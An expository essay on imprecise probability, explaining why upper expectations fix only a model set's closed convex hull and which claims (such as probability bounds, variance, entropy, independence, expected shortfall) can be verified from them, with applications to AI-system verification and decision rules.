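# What upper expectations lose when a set of models is not convex

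## Sets of models, upper expectations and the convex hull

Probability theory normally describes an uncertain situation with a single probability distribution, which assigns a number to each possible outcome so that the numbers add up to one. Often the evidence is not enough to fix those numbers. Imprecise probability deals with this case by using a set of distributions and working out what follows whichever of them is right. The usual tool is the set's upper expectation, a function that gives, for each payoff, its largest average value under any distribution in the set.

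Upper expectations are convenient, but they lose information. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and nobody knows which. Every payoff then has the same upper expectation as it would if the chance could be any number from 0.2 to 0.8, even though only the second case allows a fair coin.

One reason not to rely on a single distribution is that it can make someone who knows nothing about a process almost certain of its outcome. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, repeats an example of Henry Kyburg's. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might give heads a probability of 1/2 because nothing favours either side. If she also treats the tosses as independent, she must assign a probability above 0.999 to getting between 498,000 and 502,000 heads in a million tosses.

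Halpern's other example is a bag of 100 marbles, 30 red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on blue. Most would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. This is a version of Ellsberg's paradox, published in 1961. A set of distributions, in which red has chance 0.3 and blue has any chance from 0 to 0.7, describes what people know about the bag.

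### A coin with two possible biases

Take a finite list of outcomes. A *model* is a probability distribution P over the outcomes. A *gamble* X is a payoff that depends on the outcome, so it consists of a real number X(ω) for each outcome ω, with losses counted as negative payoffs. The expected value of X under P is the average payoff, weighted by the model's probabilities:

E_P(X) = Σ P(ω) X(ω), summed over all outcomes ω.

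A *model set* M is a non-empty collection of models that someone considers possible. It can have any shape, such as two isolated points, a curve, or a region with a hole in it. The *upper expectation* U_M(X) is the supremum of E_P(X) over all models P in M, the smallest number that no model's expectation of X exceeds. The *lower expectation* L_M(X) is the infimum, the largest number that no model's expectation of X falls below.

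Model A gives heads a chance of 0.2, model B gives heads a chance of 0.8, and the set M contains only A and B. M has no weights, so there is no probability that the coin is of type A. A bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails has expected value 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B, so its lower expectation is 0.2 and its upper expectation is 0.8. The same calculation works for other gambles, and it is useful to compare the results with the expected values under a fair coin, which is not in M.

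| Gamble | Under A | Under B | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Under a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on heads, 0 on tails | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0 on heads, 1 on tails | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 on heads, −1 on tails | −0.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 1 on heads, −1 on tails | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The lower expectation needs no separate treatment because the smallest expected value of X is minus the largest expected value of −X. Thus L_M(X) = −U_M(−X), and the values of U_M on all gambles determine L_M.

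The fair coin's value lies between A's and B's in every row, and this is no accident of the four gambles. Let a gamble pay h on heads and t on tails. Under a coin with chance p of heads its expected value is

t + p(h − t),

which is a straight line in p. A straight line over the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 takes its largest value at one end and its smallest at the other. So if M′ contains every coin with a chance of heads from 0.2 to 0.8, then M′ has the same upper and lower expectations as {A, B}, for every gamble on one toss. Adding the whole stretch between the two models has changed none of the numbers.

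The models in that stretch are mixtures of A and B. A *mixture* of models is a weighted average of them. For a weight λ between 0 and 1, the mixture λA + (1 − λ)B gives heads the chance 0.2λ + 0.8(1 − λ) = 0.8 − 0.6λ, so a weight of one half gives the fair coin. A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. The *closed convex hull* of M is the smallest convex set that contains M and is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. The hull of {A, B} is the set of models that give heads a chance between 0.2 and 0.8, endpoints included.

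The convex hull is closed because adding limits to a set, like adding mixtures, leaves its upper expectations unchanged. For example, take all coins whose chance of heads is strictly less than 0.8. No coin in that set reaches 0.8, but the upper expectation of the bet on heads is still 0.8. This loss hardly ever matters, since the set already contains coins arbitrarily close to 0.8. Losing mixtures matters more, because a mixture can be far from every model in the set. The fair coin, for instance, is 0.3 away from both A and B.

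Closed convex sets of models are called *credal sets*, though usage varies. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025) reserves the term for closed convex sets, while noting that any set of distributions induces lower and upper expectations. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (Cozman, 2013) applies it to any set of probability measures. The narrower usage is safer here, because under the wider one "uncertainty is a credal set" does not specify whether the set includes mixtures of its models, which is the central question here.

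### The correspondence theorem

The coin example generalizes. On a finite outcome space, two model sets M and N have the same upper expectation for every gamble exactly when they have the same closed convex hull. Halpern states this for lower expectations, and it also holds for upper expectations because L_M(X) = −U_M(−X).

There is a companion result, due to Peter Huber, which identifies the functions that can be upper expectations at all. Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, present it together with the facts about convexity. A function U that gives each gamble a number is the upper expectation of some model set if and only if it has these properties:

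- U(X + Y) ≤ U(X) + U(Y) for all gambles X and Y;
- U(aX + b) = aU(X) + b whenever a ≥ 0 and b is a constant;
- U(X) ≤ U(Y) whenever X never pays more than Y.

The inequality in the first property reflects the imprecision, since the two sides would be equal with a single model. For the coin, the bet on heads and the bet on tails each have upper expectation 0.8, but holding both bets always pays exactly 1, which is less than the sum, 1.6.

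Together, these results give a one-to-one correspondence between closed convex sets of models and functions with the three properties. The set corresponding to U consists of every model P for which E_P(X) ≤ U(X) for all gambles X. Halpern and Pucella point out that this is the largest set that has U as its upper expectation.

For the coin, the recipe starts from the upper expectations alone. The bet on heads has upper expectation 0.8, so the chance of heads is at most 0.8. The bet on tails also has upper expectation 0.8, so the chance of heads is at least 0.2. Every other gamble gives a constraint that already follows from these two. The recipe therefore returns the whole interval from 0.2 to 0.8, including the fair coin, whether the upper expectations came from {A, B}, from the interval, or from the set {0.2, 0.37, 0.8}.

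It matters that U covers all gambles, because upper probabilities, the upper expectations of gambles that pay 1 if an event occurs and 0 otherwise, lose strictly more. Halpern compares two bags of 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. We know only that the first bag holds at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles, and that the second holds exactly as many blue as yellow. Every event has the same lower and upper probability for both bags. But a gamble that pays 1 on blue and −1 on yellow has an expected value of exactly 0 for the second bag, and anything from −0.5 to 0.5 for the first. (Halpern prints −1 and 1, but the probability of blue cannot exceed one half, so neither can the difference.) Both sets of models are convex, so this loss does not come from a lack of convexity, and using gambles instead of events repairs it. No gamble on a single toss can show which mixtures are missing from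 a set, because the theorem covers every gamble.

### Proof on a finite outcome space

Halpern states the theorem without proving it. The argument is short, and it shows where the information goes.

Start with mixtures. Expected value is linear in the model: for models P and Q in M and a weight λ,

E_{λP + (1 − λ)Q}(X) = λE_P(X) + (1 − λ)E_Q(X).

The expected value of X under a mixture of two models in M is a weighted average of its expected values under those models, so it is at most U_M(X). The same holds for mixtures of any finite number of models. It also holds for limits of such mixtures. If models P₁, P₂, … converge to P, then their expected values of X converge to E_P(X), because each is a finite sum, and a limit of numbers that are all at most U_M(X) is also at most U_M(X). The closed convex hull of M consists of these mixtures and their limits, so passing from M to its hull cannot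 raise the upper expectation of any gamble. It cannot lower it either, because the hull contains M. Two sets with the same hull therefore have the same upper expectation.

For the converse, let C be the closed convex hull of M and let Q be a model outside C. We claim that some gamble has a higher expected value under Q than under every model in C.

With n outcomes, a model is a point in n-dimensional space whose coordinates are its probabilities. Since C is closed and bounded, it contains a point P* at the smallest distance from Q. Define a gamble by

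X(ω) = Q(ω) − P*(ω),

which pays where Q puts more probability than P* does and costs where Q puts less. Now pick any P in C and move a small fraction s of the way from P* towards P. Convexity keeps the new point inside C, so it cannot be closer to Q than P* is. Writing out the squared distances, this means

−2s [E_P(X) − E_{P*}(X)] + s² |P − P*|² ≥ 0.

Divide by s and let s shrink to zero. What remains is E_P(X) ≤ E_{P*}(X). So P* gives X its highest expected value anywhere in C, and U_M(X) = E_{P*}(X). Under Q, on the other hand,

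E_Q(X) − E_{P*}(X) = Σ (Q(ω) − P*(ω))² > 0.

The expected value of the gamble X under Q therefore exceeds its upper expectation by exactly the squared distance from Q to the hull. The models that give X one fixed expected value form a flat surface, or hyperplane. If that value lies between U_M(X) and E_Q(X), the hyperplane separates C from Q.

If two model sets have different closed convex hulls, one hull contains a model Q that the other lacks. The gamble X just built for Q has an upper expectation of at least E_Q(X) over the hull that contains Q, and strictly less than E_Q(X) over the other. So the upper expectations differ, which completes the proof.

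In the coin example, suppose Q has a 0.9 chance of heads. The nearest model in the interval is B, which has a 0.8 chance of heads, so the differences in probability are 0.1 on heads and −0.1 on tails. The gamble that pays those amounts has expected value 0.08 under Q and an upper expectation of 0.06. The gap is 0.02, which is 0.1² + 0.1². The construction doesn't work for the fair coin, which lies in the hull and so is at distance zero from it. A flat surface can separate a set from a point outside its convex hull, but not from a point between two of its members, because at least one of those members would be on the same side as the point.

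### "A or B" and a mixture of A and B

A mixture of A and B is a single, fully specified model. For example, if somebody draws a coin blindly from a box holding one of each type and tosses it once, the chance of heads is the same as for a fair coin. "A or B" attaches no chance to either type. Anyone who holds "A or B" can claim that the chance of heads is at least 0.3 away from one half, since this is true under both A and B, but it is false for the fair coin. On one toss, adding the fair coin to the set containing A and B doesn't change the upper expectation of any payoff, though on two tosses of the same coin it can.

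Sometimes the convex hull is still the right set to use. Suppose the box contains the two types of coin in an unknown proportion, and the question is about the procedure "draw a coin, then toss it once". If λ is the proportion of coins with a 0.2 chance of heads, the procedure gives heads with probability 0.8 − 0.6λ, which could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The same holds if another person chooses the coin and may randomize her choice. But the mixture describes only the procedure. The drawn coin still has a chance of 0.2 or 0.8, so a question about that coin requires the original set.

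Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, make this reading explicit. Their programming language has a command, "interval", that takes two biases and produces a coin of uncertain bias. The command makes a *Knightian choice*, a choice whose outcome has no assigned probability, between a coin with the lower bias and a coin with the higher one. With inputs 0.2 and 0.8, this is the example above, and its meaning in the language is the closed interval from 0.2 to 0.8, because the language treats the Knightian choice as a coin flip whose own chance is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. Under that assumption the interval is correct. Expressing "one of these two coins, and no blend of them" requires a different primitive.

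Cozman compares two established views of what a set of models represents. On the behavioural view, it represents a person's dispositions to bet. Two people with identical lower and upper expectations then have equivalent beliefs, so insisting on a difference between a set and its convex hull is excessive. This argument is sound if lower and upper expectations are all that guides behaviour, but some rules for choosing among several options depend on more. On the sensitivity-analysis view, one model in the set is the true one and the set contains the remaining candidates, so there is no reason why a blend of two candidates should also be a candidate.

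Cozman adds that mixing models can destroy independence, since two variables can be independent under every extreme point of a credal set and dependent under other members. Liell-Cock and Staton give the example of a robot that must advance two places in two moves, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The robot arrives with probability 0.36 if both probabilities are 0.6, and with probability 0.81 if both are 0.9. The credal set for its final position is a filled triangle, which includes the even mixture of these two cases. Under that mixture, the robot arrives with probability 0.585 and never leaves the start with probability 0.085. No pair of independent moves, whatever their success probabilities, produces that distribution. The average success probability would have to be 0.75, and two independent moves with that average both succeed with probability at most 0.5625.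 So the triangle contains distributions in which success on one move makes success on the other more likely, even though the moves were independent in every case the modeller started from.

### Credal sets in practice

People readily use the convex hull, even though it can bring in unwanted models, mostly because it is easy to compute with. As Škulj notes, finding the lower expectation of a gamble over a credal set is a linear programming problem. If the set has finitely many corners, it is enough to check those. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which studies filters that stop an agent with unreliable sensors from taking unsafe actions, gives this as its reason for using convex sets. Intervals on the sensors' error rates define such sets, and testing whether an action is admissible means maximizing or minimizing a linear function over them. *Infra-Bayesian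 Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) comes from a separate line of research that also ranks choices by lower expectation, though its basic objects add an offset term to each probability distribution.

This matters most in proposals to verify AI systems against mathematical models of the world. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme she directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), wants a modelling framework that accommodates both Bayesian uncertainty, with probabilities attached, and Knightian uncertainty, without them. One kind of specification she considers is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing. Credal sets are an obvious candidate for the framework. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals for the programme's theory work, described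 them as an "elegant baseline combination" of probabilistic and nondeterministic uncertainty, and defined correctness as a bound on the probability of harm that holds for all models in a class. The probability of harm is the expected value of a gamble that pays 1 if harm occurs, so a bound that holds for the original models also holds for the hull. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the funded projects refers to "soundly" over-approximating application domains, which means using models that leave out nothing the real system might do, as a hull does. But a system checked against the hull may fail because of a model that nobody thought possible. In the coin example, a verifier who has only the hull cannot certify that the coin is biased, although both possible coins are.

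## Which properties of a model can be checked from upper expectations

The verifier can certify that the coin's chance of heads is at most 0.8 but not that the coin is biased, although both claims are true of both possible coins. This is because every mixture of A and B gives heads a chance of at most 0.8, but the even mixture is unbiased. Whether other claims about the models in a set can be certified also depends on whether they hold for every mixture of those models.

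### The convexity test

A *property* is something that each model either has or lacks, such as giving heads a chance of at most 0.8. If S is the set of models that have the property, then every model in M has it exactly when M is a subset of S. A property is *convex* if every mixture of two models that have it also has it, and *closed* if every limit of models that have it also has it.

A claim about a set of models can be checked from the set's upper expectation if the claim never holds for one set and fails for another with the same upper expectation. If the models with a given property form a closed set, the claim "every model in M has the property" can be checked this way for all M exactly when that closed set is convex.

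If S is closed and convex, it contains M exactly when it contains the closed convex hull of M, because the hull is the smallest closed convex set that contains M. The upper expectation determines the hull, so it also determines whether S contains M.

If S is not convex, there are models P and Q that have the property and a mixture R of them that lacks it. The sets {P, Q} and {P, Q, R} have the same convex hull and so the same upper expectation. Every model in the first set has the property, but R does not. A procedure that uses only the upper expectation must therefore give the same answer for both sets when asked whether every model has the property, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

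The separating gamble from the proof of the correspondence theorem also shows which upper expectations to check. Suppose the models with a given property form a closed convex set S. Each model outside S has a separating gamble, so S consists of all the models that satisfy some list of bounds, possibly infinite, of the form E_P(X) ≤ c. Every model in M then has the property exactly when U_M(X) ≤ c for every bound on the list. A closed property passes the test if and only if it can be written as such a list.

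The requirement that a property be closed matters only for models on its boundary. For example, "the chance of heads is strictly below 0.8" is convex but not closed. Adding coin B to the set of all coins that satisfy it makes the claim false without changing any upper expectation. When M is finite, convexity alone is enough, because the mixtures of finitely many models already form a closed set.

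If two properties are closed and convex, the property of having both is too, because its list of bounds combines the other two. Joining two such properties with "or", or negating one, may give a property that is not closed and convex, and most of the failures below arise in one of these ways.

The same result covers claims that *some* model in M has a property, because such a claim is false exactly when every model in M lacks the property. Upper expectations therefore determine whether the "some" claim is true, for all M, exactly when the models that lack the property form a closed convex set (or just a convex one, if M is finite). For example, they determine whether some model gives harm a probability above 1%, since the models that give harm at most 1% form a closed convex set. They don't determine whether some model in M is the fair coin, since neither A nor B is the fair coin but their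 even mixture is. They do determine whether every model in M is the fair coin, because a set with one member is closed and convex. For upper expectations to determine both the "every" and the "some" claim, the models with the property and the models without it must each form a convex set. A flat surface then separates the two sets, so apart from cases on the boundary, the property is a bound on the expected value of a single gamble.

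### Claims that survive

The simplest property to check is a bound on the probability of an event, such as the limit on the probability of harm in ARIA's definition of correctness. An event H has probability at most c under every model exactly when U_M(1_H) ≤ c, where 1_H is the gamble that pays 1 if H occurs and 0 otherwise.

A bound on a conditional probability looks harder, since P(H given E) is a ratio, P(H and E)/P(E), and the expected value of a gamble is not a ratio. But if P(E) is positive, multiplying both sides by it turns "P(H given E) ≤ c" into P(H and E) − cP(E) ≤ 0, which is

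E_P(1_H·1_E − c·1_E) ≤ 0.

This gamble pays 1 − c if E and H both occur, −c if E occurs without H, and nothing if E does not occur. The bound holds for every model in M exactly when the gamble's upper expectation is at most zero.

Halpern's two bags of marbles show why the gamble is necessary, since event probabilities cannot distinguish them. One bag has at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles, and the other has equal numbers of the two. Halpern points out that the probability of blue, given that the marble is blue or yellow, is exactly 1/2 for the bag with equal numbers but can be as low as 0 for the other. Here the gamble pays 1 − c on blue and −c on yellow. If the bag with equal numbers gives each colour probability t, the expected value is t(1 − 2c), which is never positive if c is at least 1/2. For the other bag, a model with half the marbles blue and none yellow gives 0.5(1 −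 c), which is positive for every c below 1. So the upper expectation of this gamble distinguishes the bags when c is at least 1/2 and below 1.

The bag with equal numbers could also contain only red marbles. Then E, "blue or yellow", has probability zero and the conditional probability is undefined, but the gamble has expected value zero, so the model counts as satisfying the bound. Halpern conditions a set of models by dropping those that give E probability zero, which leads to the same result because a dropped model cannot violate the bound. If E is impossible under every model, even the bound c = 0 is satisfied. To exclude this case, one can also require every model to give E a probability of at least some ε, which is another bound on an event. Requiring only a positive probability would not give a closed property. Numerical tolerance can also hide a violation when E is unlikely. If E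 has probability 0.001 and H has conditional probability 0.9, a bound of 0.5 is far too low, but the gamble's expected value is only 0.001 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.0004, which a solver with a loose tolerance might round to zero.

Bounds on quantiles can be checked from upper expectations because they are bounds on the probabilities of events. For example, the 95% quantile of a loss (called *Value-at-Risk* in finance) is at most 10 exactly when the loss is at most 10 with probability at least 0.95. "Heads is a most likely outcome" can also be checked, since it only compares the probability of heads with the probability of each other outcome.

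Variance is different, because it is not the expected value of any one gamble on one draw. (Two independent draws from the same model would make it one, namely half the squared difference between them.) It is, however, the smallest member of a family of expected values. For any number a,

E_P((X − a)²) = Var_P(X) + (E_P(X) − a)²,

and the right-hand side is smallest when a is the mean. So the variance is at least v exactly when E_P((X − a)²) is at least v for every a. That is a list of bounds on expected values, and to check it for a model set one only needs L_M((X − a)²) ≥ v for each a.

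Lower bounds on entropy work the same way. The entropy of a model P, −Σ P(ω) log P(ω), measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is the infimum of E_P(−log Q) over all models Q that give every outcome a positive probability. The entropy of P is therefore at least c exactly when E_P(−log Q) is at least c for every such Q.

*Relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a model P is from a reference model R by Σ P(ω) log(P(ω)/R(ω)). If R gives every outcome a positive probability, this sum is the largest expected value under P of log(Q/R), where Q ranges over all probability distributions on the outcomes. The relative entropy is therefore at most d exactly when every gamble log(Q/R) has expected value at most d under P, so upper expectations determine whether every model in M is within d of R.

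The two coins in the running example have the same variance, entropy and divergence from a fair coin, which makes the asymmetry easy to see. The variance in the table is for a bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and logarithms are to base 2.

| Claim about every model in M | Value under A and B | Value under the fair coin | Do upper expectations settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at least 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 | Yes |
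| Variance at most 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | No |
| Entropy at least 0.7 bits | 0.72 | 1 | Yes |
| Entropy at most 0.8 bits | 0.72 | 1 | No |
| Divergence from the fair coin at most 0.3 bits | 0.28 | 0 | Yes |
| Divergence from the fair coin at least 0.2 bits | 0.28 | 0 | No |

All six claims are true of {A, B}. The fair coin violates three of them, and those are the three that a verifier with only upper expectations cannot certify.

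### Claims that fail

Joining two alternatives with "or" is the most direct way to break convexity. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, describe a die that a manufacturer has loaded in one of two ways. Either face 1 has probability 1/12 and face 2 has 3/12, or the reverse, and each of the other faces has 1/6. The even mixture is a fair die, so "the die is loaded" fails the test. If imprecise manufacture lets the probabilities of faces 1 and 2 each be off by as much as 1/48, the two points become two short intervals, but the fair die still lies between them. Kyburg and Pittarelli also try to express the example with a Dempster–Shafer belief function, which can assign probability to a set of outcomes without dividing it among them. It can place 1/6 on the pair of faces 1 and 2, but it cannot specify that all of this goes to the same face.

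Determinism cannot be checked from upper expectations, for the same reason. "The output is always 1" can be checked, because it is a bound on the probability of an event. "The output is deterministic" joins many such bounds with "or", since it means that the output is always 1, or always 2, and so on. A program that always returns 1 and a program that always returns 2 are both deterministic, but a program that tosses a fair coin to choose between 1 and 2 is not.

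Independence, which the robot's two moves lost in a mixture, is a less obvious case because its definition contains no "or". It requires P(x, y) = P(x)P(y), and the right-hand side multiplies two probabilities that both depend on the model, which a bound on an expected value can't do. *A Probabilistic Separation Logic* (Barthe, Hsu and Liao, 2019), which presents rules for proving randomized programs correct, gives a small example. Two variables x and y are both always true under one model and both always false under another. They are independent in each model because neither varies, but in any mixture that gives both models positive weight, learning x reveals y.

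They show that this would make one of their proof rules unsound. Under this rule, if a claim holds at the end of each branch of an "if" statement, it holds at the end of the whole statement. Consider a program that tests a random variable x and then copies x into y in both branches. At the end of each branch x has a known value, so x and y are independent there. But the whole program just copies x into y, so they are not independent at the end. Because the program's own randomness decides which branch runs, its final distribution is a mixture of the branches' distributions. The rule is therefore sound only if the claim is closed under mixtures, which is the convexity condition above. Barthe, Hsu and Liao make this a side condition of the rule for soundness, not for the convenience of convex sets. *A Separation Logic for Negative Dependence* (2021), a similar system, has the same condition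 in its rule for reasoning by cases on a random variable.

Conditional independence, on which graphical models such as Bayesian networks rely, can also be lost when models are mixed. In an example of Kyburg and Pittarelli's with three yes-or-no variables, X and Z are independent given Y under each of two models. Y is false with probability 0.6 under both models. When Y is false, X is true with probability 1/6 and Z with probability 1/3 under one model, and the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/2 under the other. Under the even mixture, the probability that X is true, Y false and Z true is about 0.067, whereas conditional independence would require 0.0625. Such a difference can be enough to change which bet is best.

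Independence claims can still be checked from upper expectations if they also fix the distribution of one of the variables. The one-time pad encrypts a message by combining each bit with a bit of a random key, and Barthe, Hsu and Liao prove that the ciphertext is uniformly distributed and independent of the message. With n bits, every pair of message m and ciphertext c must then have probability P(m)/2ⁿ. Since 1/2ⁿ is constant, these equations are linear in the model, so any mixture of two solutions is also a solution. This claim can therefore be checked, but the weaker claim that the ciphertext is independent of the message cannot.

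Upper bounds on variance fail because mixing two models adds the spread between their means to the spread within each. For weights λ and 1 − λ, the variance under the mixture is

λVar_P(X) + (1 − λ)Var_Q(X) + λ(1 − λ)(E_P(X) − E_Q(X))².

The even mixture of the two coins has variance 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.25. The last term is zero when the two means are equal, so an upper bound on variance still holds after mixing models with the same mean.

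A variance limit can therefore be rescued by pinning down the mean, but a limit on tail losses cannot. Banks and regulators often measure risk by *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst share of cases, say the worst 10%. *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (2019) proves that a mixture's expected shortfall is never below the weighted average of the expected shortfalls of its parts. Lower bounds on it therefore survive, but an upper bound may not, as a small example shows:

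- Under model P the loss is 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise zero. The worst 10% of cases consist of 5% with a loss of 10 and 5% with no loss, so they average 5.
- Under model Q the loss is 5 for certain, so the worst 10% of cases also average 5.
- Under the even mixture the loss is 10 with probability 0.025, 5 with probability 0.5, and otherwise zero. The worst 10% of cases consist of 2.5% with a loss of 10 and 7.5% with a loss of 5. Their average is (0.025 × 10 + 0.075 × 5)/0.1 = 6.25.

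Under P, half of the worst tenth of outcomes have zero loss, and mixing in Q replaces those zeros with losses of 5. A mixture with weight 18/19 on P is worse than the even mixture, with an expected shortfall of about 7.37. So a risk manager who has only the upper expectations for {P, Q} cannot certify any limit below that value, although neither P nor Q has an expected shortfall above 5.

A mixture of two models can exceed a limit on expected shortfall that both models meet, even when they have the same mean. Suppose that under one model the loss is 9 with probability 0.05, 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise zero, and under another it is 5 with probability 0.2 and otherwise zero. Both have mean 1 and an expected shortfall of 5 at the 10% level, but their even mixture has an expected shortfall of 6. This fits a result in *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026),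 which studies a broad family of risk measures. One of its axioms is that choosing between two losses with the same mean by a fair coin must not produce a risk above the average of their two risks. The axiom singles out the mean-variance criterion. Apart from the mean, no measure in the family satisfies the axiom and also always assigns a higher risk to a larger loss. Expected shortfall always assigns a higher risk to a larger loss, so it violates the axiom. The same paper recommends expected shortfall over Value-at-Risk for regulation, based on a different axiom about fair coins. Following that advice has a drawback for someone working from upper expectations, who can check limits on Value-at-Risk but not on expected shortfall.

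Statisticians who study forecasts draw much the same distinction. They call a quantity *elicitable* if, under some scoring rule, only reporting its true value gives the best average score. *On the properties of the Lambda value at risk* (2016) cites a 1985 result of Osband's that if a quantity is elicitable, then for any value t the distributions for which it equals t form a convex set. This holds because the average score of a report is linear in the distribution, so a report that is uniquely best under both P and Q is also uniquely best under any mixture of them. Gneiting showed in 2011 that expected shortfall violates this condition. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) shows that variance does too, using two distributions that have equal variances and different means, as coins A and B do.

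Asking whether a quantity is elicitable is close to asking whether claims about it can be checked from upper expectations, but the two questions are not identical. Osband's condition concerns claims that a quantity equals t, while safety claims are usually one-sided. For example, upper expectations can be used to check a lower bound on variance, but not its exact value. Some claims can also be checked even though the quantity is not elicitable. The most likely outcome is not elicitable in general, but claims about which outcome is most likely can be checked because the distributions that share it form a convex set.

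### Hypotheses and permitted behaviours

The consequence of a failed check depends on what M lists. Suppose first that M lists hypotheses about the environment, one of which is true. The hull contains M, so if every model in the hull has a property, the true model has it, whether or not the property is convex. If the check on the hull fails, though, the property may still hold for every hypothesis. In the tail-loss example, "expected shortfall is at most 6" is true under P and under Q but fails for a mixture in the hull. That mixture is a spurious counterexample because nobody proposed it as a hypothesis.

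If M is closed, a counterexample in the hull is certain to belong to M when it is a *corner*, meaning a model that is not a mixture of other models in the hull. Any model in the hull that is not in M is a mixture of members of M, so it cannot be a corner. If a bound on a single gamble fails anywhere in the hull, it fails at a corner, because a gamble's highest expected value over the hull occurs at one. If a property fails only at models that are not corners, the verifier has to check M itself. Cozman discusses *strong independence*, which requires two variables to be independent at every corner of a credal set but allows them to be dependent elsewhere. Upper expectations determine whether this weaker requirement holds, but even when it does, M may contain a model that is not a corner and under which the variables are dependent.

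For "some" claims the error is the opposite. If a plan would succeed under some hypothesis in M, it would also succeed under some model in the hull, but the reverse need not hold. Similarly, someone who concludes from the hull that the coin might be fair would be wrong, because neither of the possible coins is fair.

Now suppose that M is a specification, so a system complies if its model belongs to M. If we store the specification as an upper expectation, we accept a system with model P whenever E_P(X) ≤ U_M(X) for every gamble X, that is, whenever P is in the hull. Rejections are still reliable, since any model outside the hull is outside M. But the verifier can now accept forbidden behaviour, whereas with hypotheses the hull only made it too cautious. For example, suppose a compiler may evaluate two function calls in either order, provided that it always uses the same order. The specification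 has two members, "always left first" and "always right first". A compiler that tosses a fair coin each time lies halfway between them, so it passes every check on expected values even though it doesn't always use the same order.

Research on program verification has often accepted this, with good reason. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2024) treats a choice that a program leaves open much as Liell-Cock and Staton treat a Knightian choice. An adversary makes the choice, possibly by tossing a biased coin, so the program's possible output distributions form a convex set. Convexity makes it possible to work out the meaning of a sequence of commands from the meanings of the individual commands. Varacca and Winskel had proved in 2006 that no suitable way of combining meanings exists for arbitrary sets of distributions. Taking the convex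 hull is harmless for claims about security. In one of the paper's examples, an adversary sets y, and then the program sets x by a fair coin toss. The probability that x and y match is exactly 1/2 whatever the adversary chooses, whether or not she randomizes. That is a linear condition on the model, so it holds throughout the convex set.

This limits what the logic of Zilberstein and colleagues can express. It has a connective for "the adversary chooses between these outcomes", but its language for describing distributions leaves out "or" and "there exists". If "or" were included, one could start from a program that sets x to 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each and falsely derive that either x is always 1 or x is always 2. They don't expect the omission to matter much in practice, because a proof usually needs only that x takes a permitted value in every run, which the logic can still express.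 This is reasonable for conditions on single runs, but it doesn't cover determinism, which is a condition on how different runs relate.

A specification that permits finitely many behaviours can still be checked by comparing the system with each behaviour separately. The randomizing compiler fails against "always left first" because it sometimes starts on the right, and against "always right first" because it sometimes starts on the left. The same method works for hypotheses, so a verifier can certify that the coin is biased by checking coin A and coin B separately.

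## Choosing once under several models

People use model sets to choose between actions as well as to certify claims, and some ways of choosing need more than the set's upper expectation. Suppose the coin whose chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8 will be tossed once, and someone may first choose a bet that pays 1 on heads, a bet that pays 1 on tails, or a sure payment of 0.6. A *menu* is a list of available options, each of which is a gamble.

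| Option | Under A | Under B | Lower expectation | Under a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bet on tails | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sure payment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

### Three rules and what they depend on

The *worst-case rule*, also called Gamma-maximin, chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. Here it chooses the sure payment, since each bet may be worth only 0.2.

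*Maximality* rejects an option only if a single other option has a higher expected payoff under every model. It rejects nothing here, because each option does better than each of the others under one of the two coins.

*E-admissibility*, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in the 1970s, keeps an option if it has the highest expected payoff on the menu under at least one model. The bet on tails is best under A and the bet on heads is best under B, so the rule keeps both bets and rejects the sure payment.

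If we replace {A, B} with its hull, the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, the worst-case rule still chooses the sure payment and maximality still keeps all three options. But E-admissibility now also keeps the sure payment, because 0.6 is the highest expected payoff when the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6.

The worst-case rule gives the same answer for both sets because it uses only lower expectations. Maximality rejects f in favour of g when E_P(g − f) > 0 for every model P. If this holds for two models, it holds for all their mixtures, so adding missing mixtures never changes what maximality rejects. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, shows that adding a missing limit sometimes does. Suppose the chance of heads is above 0.4 and at most 0.75, and compare a bet that pays 1 on heads with a sure payment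 of 0.4. The bet is better under every model, so maximality rejects the sure payment. If we add the coin with a chance of exactly 0.4, the two options tie under that coin and maximality keeps both. The worst-case rule treats them as equal with or without that coin, since both have lower expectation 0.4.

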